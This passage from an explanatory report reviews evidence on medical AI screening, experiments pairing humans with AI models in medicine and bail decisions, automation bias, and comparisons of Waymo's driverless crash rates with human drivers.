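Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues published the system's pivotal trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. Ten American primary-care sites enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after a short training course. An independent reading centre determined who had the disease, using photographs covering more of the retina and a cross-sectional scan.

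Among the 819 patients with complete results, the program detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy (the target was 85%) and cleared 90.7% of the others (the target was 82.5%). The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The program gave a result for 96% of patients, whereas Google's program rejected more than a fifth of the photographs in Thai clinics. However, doctors did not read the same photographs, so the trial can't show that the program outperforms them.

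In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR on terms that closely followed the trial:

- **Patients:** adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Pregnant women are excluded, as are people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or with past laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.
- **Equipment:** one model of camera, the Topcon NW400.
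- **Task:** detecting more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and no other eye disease.
- **Result:** referral to an eye specialist, or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the program gives no result, and staff have to retake them or refer the patient.

The licence terms define correct use of the program, and they cover more than its accuracy. Retinopathy can progress quickly during pregnancy, so advice to come back in a year could be dangerous even if the program had read the photograph correctly. The program can enforce some terms, for example by rejecting a blurred photograph, but only the staff can find out whether a patient is pregnant or has had laser treatment. A patient with a negative result may still have glaucoma, which the program does not test for.

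Later trials measured the program's effects in practice. A 2023 trial in a Bangladeshi eye clinic, which randomised clinic days, found that specialists completed about 40% more patient visits per hour when the program screened patients first. In 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues tested it on 164 Americans aged 8 to 21, all too young for the authorised use. Everyone assigned to the program had the eye examination during a diabetes appointment, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way had one within six months. At that attendance rate, even a specialist who made no mistakes would miss most of the disease. The program's advantage also depended on whether patients followed up, and 64% of those with an abnormal result saw a specialist.

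## Experiments on adding a human to the machine

On average, in experiments that scored the person, the machine and the two together, people did better with a machine than without one, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These results give less support than Sweden's MASAI trial might for the idea that a human reviewer generally makes a good machine safer. In that trial, radiologists kept false alarms down by rejecting most of the program's strongest warnings.

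### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy or the quality of a text, so Vaccaro and her co-authors converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. This is the pair's average score minus the average score of the better of the two alone, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If the pair averages 70%, the AI alone averages 75% and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is about −0.5.

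The average over 370 effect sizes was −0.23, which would be a loss of 2.3 points in that example. It varied with the task and with who was better alone:

| Results included | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
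| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The pairs did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), though the researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies with this kind of result. An employer who only compares staff with and without the tool would see that gain but could miss that the tool alone did better still.

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, each time with an AI that was 73% accurate. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They would also have scored about 69% by following the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and their own judgment on the rest, so their choices about when to trust it were no better than chance. With the birds, no random mixture could have exceeded 81%, so people must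 have recognised many of the cases where the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which they didn't test, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine at it.

Arithmetic also works against reviewers of good machines. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *f* of its correct answers. The pair's error rate is then

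*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and the review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Take a reviewer who corrects half the errors and spoils 3% of the correct answers. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, this reviewer cuts the error rate to 12.4%. If the machine is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 3.9%.

That calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If each of the machine's errors does 20 times as much harm as a correct answer the reviewer spoils, the reviewer reduces total harm by over 40% even with the better machine. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people in the process may be worthwhile if they catch rare, very harmful errors. Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they can't show whether people catch such errors.

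The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital, but it is better evidence against assuming that a reviewer necessarily helps.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference in Vaccaro's analysis. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this is because most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the AI.

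Berger and colleagues went back to the same 74 papers and coded all 370 conditions for features that help people learn, with two researchers coding each condition. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The researchers then estimated *g* with and without this feedback, averaging over many statistical models and giving more weight to those that explained the data better:

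| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true value. Across all studies, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't, and Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The evidence was much stronger among studies with explanations, where the ratio was 21. An explanation may teach people where the AI goes wrong if they also get feedback, but otherwise it may just make a wrong answer more convincing.

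However, the 0.30 comes from just 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The pattern held after checks against the other factors in Vaccaro's analysis, but these can't replace a randomised comparison. The reanalysis gives good reason to think that the original average understates how well people do once they have had time to learn a system's faults, but it doesn't establish that, when the machine is better than the person, feedback would make the pair better than the machine alone.

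People in many safety-critical jobs also get poor feedback. A radiologist who passes a mammogram as normal may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, and a judge who jails someone never learns how that person would have behaved if released. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps only when it is accurate and timely.

### Doctors with a language model

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4, then one of the leading language models. Both groups could use their usual reference sources. The physicians had an hour for up to six difficult cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so they could not have been in the model's training data. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each,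 a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group had written each answer.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). They gained little or nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it scored 92% on its own.

GPT-4 had human help even when it worked "alone". The researchers had refined its instructions, and clinicians had already condensed each patient's story into a written case. The scoring also rewarded a full written account of the evidence, which a language model can produce much faster than a doctor with about ten minutes per case. But the doctors could have pasted the whole case into the same model, so the gap still needs explaining. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*,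 a 2026 review, adds that the doctors may have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, but notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and trials with real patients have begun to appear. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. In one group, a language model read the officers' notes during consultations and alerted them to possible mistakes.

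The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not show whether the AI helped patients, though it makes a large benefit unlikely. Clinicians in the AI group did write better notes and treatment plans.

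An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts. It rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of it in full and another 57.3% in part. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified, a figure that covers both accepted and rejected advice. This suggests much good advice went unused. Agweyu and colleagues didn't test the model alone, so the trial can't show whether it would have done better without the clinicians. The panel rated 4% of the alerts as unsafe or inappropriate, which is a reason for caution about letting the model act alone.

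Human oversight looks more useful in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 randomised trial of the medical language model AMIE. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant fabrications, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report didn't clearly state. They caught most of these, and their assessments with AMIE contained fewer errors than those without it. The cardiologists were checking claims against a patient's file, which is easier than judging a prediction that nobody can yet verify. The trial also didn't directly test AMIE working autonomously.

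### Patients with a chatbot

A person can also worsen a machine's performance by giving it too little information. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Science News' report on medical chatbots, traced how this happens. In the study, 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

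Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and significantly worse at naming conditions.

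In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, some 26 percentage points below their accuracy without users. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only some of the relevant information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

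At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were right, and users were barely better than chance at picking those out. Someone with no medical training has little basis for choosing between them.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone actually in pain might describe it more fully. All three models are out of date. But neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real users would do, so a newer model's higher exam score wouldn't show that its users would do better.

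### A judge with a risk score

GPT-4 and the chatbots did better alone than the people who used them, but in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm did worse alone than the judge who used it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first hearings at which a judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a promise to return. In a randomly chosen subset of the hearings, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, and its recommendation.

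Outcomes are missing here too, as in the earlier bail research, but randomisation solves part of the problem. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases more of them in one group, the judge must be demanding needless bail from correspondingly fewer. The difference in errors between the groups can therefore be measured without knowing the total number of errors in either.

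Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the difference was close to zero. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 25% after seeing it. The researchers could only estimate a range for how well the score would have done alone, but that range showed that using it alone would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Llama 3, given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

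This seems to contradict the New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm outperformed the judges. Part of the explanation may be that the two systems used different thresholds. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, it called for cash bail 36.5% of the time, but the judge imposed cash bail only 25.2% of the time. Kleinberg's team compared its algorithm with judges at the same release rate. A score that ranks defendants well can still lead to worse decisions than a judge's if the county sets the threshold too low. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against this particular rule than against an algorithm with a better threshold.

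Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and call their results an illustration of the method. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider research and likewise concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Why supervision fails

Automation bias lowers *c*, the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer corrects. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

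Bad advice can make people's decisions less accurate than they would have been with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy well below its starting level. According to the review, people also defer more when an answer is hard to check. Trust can carry over from one product to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system later trusted systems that were less capable.

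The opposite mistake, overriding correct outputs, raises *f*. The Kenyan clinicians probably made it when they ignored sound alerts, as did the Stockholm radiologists who tended to dismiss cancers that only the program had flagged. Training people to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but override more correct ones. Reviewers need to tell good outputs from bad ones, and general warnings about AI don't teach that.

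Attention is a separate problem, which Bainbridge described in 1983. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how attention changes as machines take over more of the work, from gathering or analysing information, to recommending or selecting an action, to carrying it out. As the machine did more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

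The trade-off is awkward because an organisation sees the routine gains every day and the losses only when something breaks. The size of the losses in a given control room is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where the parts interact in ways that a simple task doesn't reproduce. Losses of this kind are still plausible in driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), another review, found that drivers' awareness of the road deteriorated when they did other things while the car was helping to drive. The evidence on partial automation is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025) that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but that studies of mental workload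 disagree.

Better machines make the supervisor's job harder in one respect. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 50 a day, an error comes up about once a month. The reviewer gets almost no practice at recognising errors and has little reason to expect one in the next case. Inserting known errors into the work, as airport security does with fake images of weapons, gives reviewers practice and immediate feedback. But it takes up their time and prepares them only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to insert.

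### Dividing the cases

Instead of asking a person to check every output, an organisation can give some cases to the machine and the rest to people. There is little direct evidence on this approach. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and the machine in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

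The case for dividing by confidence is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a program is sure about 800 of 1,000 cases and unsure about 200:

| Who decides | Errors in the 800 sure cases | Errors in the 200 unsure cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| People | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Machine takes the sure cases, people the unsure ones | 16 | 30 | 46 |

Dividing the cases beats using either people or the machine alone because each gets the cases it handles better. This works only if people are better at the cases the machine is unsure about, and they may not be, since those cases may also confuse a doctor. If people made 60 errors on those 200 cases, the total would be 76 and the machine would do better alone. A test therefore has to measure people's accuracy on the cases they would receive, because their average over all cases could be misleading.

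The more dangerous failure is a wrong answer given with high confidence. At a new hospital with a different scanner, the program might still give high-confidence answers in 800 cases but get 64 of them wrong. Dividing the work this way would then produce 94 errors, compared with 70 if people did everything, and nobody would be reviewing the cases with most of the errors. In the Spanish AITIC trial, radiologists still read the images that the software had cleared. A clinic that stops doing this needs to keep checking a random sample of those images. In this example, checking 200 of the high-confidence cases would turn up about 16 errors instead of the usual 4.

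Choosing which cases get the machine's advice sometimes helps little. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched their Wisconsin data for the best rule on when to show the judge the risk score. The best rule was to show it only for defendants with high scores and a warning about violence, and this reduced errors by just one percentage point.

When there is time for two opinions, the person and the machine can judge each case separately before anyone compares the results, as in the Stockholm screening trial. Neither opinion can influence the other, so automation bias can't affect the first reading. Berger and colleagues say that combining independent judgments statistically has a good record. The arrangement helps when the person and the machine make different mistakes, but it saves less work than dividing the cases between them, and someone still has to settle the disagreements.

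The roles can also be reversed, with the person doing the job and the machine watching for mistakes. The Kenyan system worked this way, as does automatic emergency braking in cars. The person stays in practice and knows what is happening, and the machine doesn't get bored waiting for something rare. This makes sense where people are good at the routine work. But if the machine is much better at that work, as a driverless car may be on familiar streets, keeping a person in charge gives up most of the benefit of using it.

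None of these arrangements helps if a machine fails faster than a person can respond. A second reader can take a day to read a mammogram, but the operator of a test car may have only a second or two to react, as Uber's safety operator did before a fatal crash in 2018. A company has to show that a machine is safe enough without a supervisor if it can fail that fast.

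## Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo's taxis have no one at the wheel to take over, so their crash record shows how they drive without a supervisor. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes the mileage, crashes and human benchmark for each area, so anyone can redo the calculation behind its claim of 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

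### From miles to a percentage

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the benchmark for human drivers is 3.77. Multiplying each rate by 271.3 million miles gives:

- Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 = about 182 crashes
- human drivers over the same distance: 3.77 × 271.3 = about 1,023 crashes

The reduction is 1 − 182/1,023, or 82%. The count covers injuries to anyone inside or outside the taxi, regardless of who was at fault. With this many crashes, chance has little effect on the estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. The estimate depends more on the choices made in calculating the human figure.

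| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar everywhere, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The Bay Area therefore accounts for 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers, but only 30% of the miles. In the other four areas, Waymo's cars had about 127 crashes, 73% fewer than the 471 expected of human drivers. The cars may cope with San Francisco as well as with Phoenix, but police may also record crashes more completely in some cities than in others, and Waymo acknowledges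 evidence of such differences.

### Making the two counts match

The rules for reporting crashes of driverless cars and human-driven cars are very different. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021. Until June 2025 they had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. Crashes of human-driven cars enter the state databases only if someone reports them to the police. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports, but many such reports concern very light contact. Waymo analysed reported collisions, leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and found that in 41% of them neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

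Waymo deals with this mainly by comparing only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes still go unreported, so Waymo divides the rate in police records by 0.68. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

The correction is reasonable in principle. Waymo has to report any alleged injury, even if the police never hear of it, so comparing its full count with police records alone would be unfair to Waymo. However, the 32% is a national estimate based on several sources, including a telephone survey, and Waymo can't give a confidence interval for it. The 74% would be the right figure if human drivers reported every injury crash, which they certainly don't.

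Location within a city also matters. Taxi passengers mostly travel in dense districts, where people crash more often than in quiet suburbs. Since October 2024 Waymo has therefore weighted the human crash rate of each small area, about half a square mile, by how much its taxis drive there. Release notes from Waymo (2025) show the effect on data up to July 2024, when the adjustment raised the human injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, or by 29%. If the same ratio still holds, removing the two corrections from the current figures would have these effects:

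| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Expected over 271.3 million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Without the location adjustment | about 2.92 | about 790 | 77% |
| Without the underreporting correction | about 2.56 | about 695 | 74% |
| Without either | about 1.98 | about 540 | 66% |

The bottom row is too harsh on Waymo, because both corrections address real problems, but even then about two thirds of the human injury crashes would disappear. The location adjustment also doesn't account for time of day. People crash more often late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the hours when its taxis drive.

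The benchmark covers only surface streets, although *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) has since provided a separate one for freeways. Waymo doesn't say outright whether the 271.3 million miles include its freeway driving. If they do, the crash rate calculated for surface streets is somewhat too low. For example, if a tenth of the miles were on freeways and had no injury crashes, the 182 crashes would have occurred over 244 million street miles, and the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%.

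Waymo also counts a crash only if something touched its car while the car was in traffic. If a taxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it swerve into each other, the comparison leaves the crash out, even though Waymo may have to report it to NHTSA. Waymo excludes these crashes because police databases don't list vehicles that nothing touched, so a human driver who did the same thing wouldn't be counted either. This makes the comparison consistent, but it can't show whether driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do. The comparison also leaves out taxis hit while waiting in legal parking spaces, again to match the police data, but includes those hit while stopped in a live lane.

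The human and driverless crash rates must also use the same unit. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash figure would understate the human rate by about 40%.

### Serious injuries and airbags

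Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers have over the same distance. Its rates imply 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With only three crashes, the confidence interval needs careful interpretation.

Counts of rare, independent events usually follow a Poisson distribution. The lower limit is 0.62, the average at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 8.77, the average at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 58 gives 1% and 15%, so the data are compatible with a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The human benchmark adds little uncertainty because it is based on billions of miles.

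Even the low end is a large reduction, but the figures for individual cities are much less certain. Waymo's charts show a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance. A car as dangerous as the local drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

Both sides of this comparison use police assessments of injuries, and Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting. But Waymo has to request the police report for each of its crashes, and a case whose report hasn't arrived isn't counted. If five missing cases turned out to be serious, the total would be 8 and the reduction 86%.

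Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed may give the most reliable comparison. Waymo's cars were in 0.29 such crashes per million miles, against 1.61 for human drivers, which is also a reduction of 82%. The human rate includes no upward correction for underreporting, and no one has to judge whether a symptom such as a sore neck counts as an injury. The location adjustment raised the airbag benchmark by only 18% in the 2024 data, and undoing an adjustment of that size would leave a reduction of about 79%.

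### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the figures for human drivers unadjusted and narrowed the driverless figures to comparable crashes. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried costly sensors or a well-known company's name. At least two of the three had to agree on the final answer.

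The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Of the remaining 736, they judged 22% certainly or possibly worth reporting to the police. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, 64 of them with nobody at the wheel.

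Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is a 68% reduction, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% after allowing for chance in the 64 crashes. The researchers used crash descriptions to judge which crashes people would normally have reported. These judgments are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140.

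IIHS's announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also reports that the rate of injury crashes alone was 81% lower for Waymo than for human drivers. That is almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%, although Waymo raised the human count to allow for unreported crashes, while IIHS lowered Waymo's count by leaving out crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. For example, IIHS's researchers judged that the police would probably not have heard about a crash in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene.

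Most of the gap between 68% and 82% arises because the lower figure includes crashes that only damaged property, where Waymo's advantage is smaller. Over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers likewise found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. Even a cautious car can be hit by other drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

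The results also differ by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. Waymo began driverless service in Austin only in 2024 and has driven so few miles there that a handful of crashes can change the percentage greatly. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, since Waymo's own figures show the largest reduction in injury crashes there.

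Two differences in method probably explain part of this. IIHS used the human crash rate for the whole urban area, including its quieter parts, and did not adjust for where the taxis drove. According to Waymo's release notes, California police reports miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is also in California, and the reduction there was 71%, so gaps in the police records can't be the whole explanation. The evidence that Waymo's cars avoid injuries in San Francisco is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they avoid minor collisions there.

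Waymo stopped showing the comparison of police-reported crashes on its website in June 2025, citing the California problem and a wish to focus on more serious outcomes. Both reasons are defensible, but the comparison was also one of Waymo's less flattering measures. Researchers can still download the figures.

### Insurance claims

People can make insurance claims whether or not a driver calls the police, so Di Lillo and colleagues, working with Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used claims to study 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises their results. Other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries. Per mile, this was 88% and 92% fewer claims than for human-driven cars in the same places.

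Two injury claims are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. If about 25 would be expected at the human rate, the result is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 71% to 99%, allowing only for chance. The range for the nine property claims is somewhat narrower, from about 77% to 95%.

Liability claims are also weighted towards crashes for which the taxi was responsible, because a driver who runs into the back of a stationary taxi usually has no claim against its owner. Waymo's crash rates count crashes regardless of who was responsible, so it is unsurprising that the claims show a larger reduction.

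Critics cited by Infobae argue that comparing a new car full of sensors with the average car on the road, which may be old, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Those percentages imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so newer equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

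### Which crashes disappear

Waymo's figures by crash type show the largest reduction in injury crashes, compared with human drivers, at intersections. Over the miles its taxis had driven by June 2026, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo's cars had 88. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human ones. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo staff on the first 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction at intersections.

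The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares only the share of all crashes that each crash type makes up, so it can also include companies that don't publish their mileage. It covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for its national sample of human crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46.

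Each crash type's share of the total can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people. If a driverless car had ten times as many crashes of every type as a person, the shares would be the same. The shares can only show differences in the mix of crash types, and here they agree with the mileage studies. The language model assigned the right crash type in about 74% of the cases that Jang could check. Its errors make the single-vehicle difference look smaller, because it labeled too many crashes as single-vehicle. The turning result is less certain, because the federal data can't be used to check how often the model got that category right.

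In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. The ratio for human drivers as a group is one to one, because each such crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. A car that brakes abruptly could improve its ratio by being hit more often, but that doesn't seem to explain Waymo's result, since IIHS found that other drivers also hit its cars from behind less often per mile. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was about one to seven, but the sample was so small that the ratio could plausibly have been anything from zero to almost one to two.

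### Empty cars

A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger or a charging station has nobody inside to get hurt. In Jang's data, 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. People were injured in 14% of the empty-car crashes that Jang compared, 44% of those with occupied driverless cars, and 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers.

The figure for all driverless crashes was 28%, 38 percentage points below the human figure. Counting only occupied cars reduces the gap to 22 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. This adjustment is rough because taxis with passengers may drive different routes at different times from empty ones.

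The 42% applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to the 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile. If all of Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as those with occupied cars did, its 182 injury crashes would become 182 × 0.44/0.28, or about 286, which is still 72% below the human benchmark. This crude calculation combines Jang's older, multi-company sample with Waymo's newer record, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

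The airbag results are better evidence that most of Waymo's advantage doesn't come from its cars sometimes driving empty, since Waymo says its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Airbags in Waymo's cars went off in 0.05 crashes per million miles, 95% fewer than the 1.06 for human-driven cars.

Empty driving also matters because it adds miles that carry nobody. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes per million miles with a passenger would be 0.67/0.6, or about 1.1, which is 70% below the human benchmark. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before it caused a net rise in crashes. Its own crash rates imply a much higher threshold, since 5.6 Waymo miles produce as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile. But that holds only for trips that people would otherwise have driven. If a passenger would otherwise have taken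 the train, the taxi ride only adds to the risk of a crash on the roads.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has claimed that cars using its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" system go about 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with about 699,000 for the average American driver. In Waymo's units, that is 0.20 major collisions per million miles against 1.43, a reduction of 86%. The reduction is similar to Waymo's, but Tesla's figure is for cars with a driver who is supposed to watch the road throughout.

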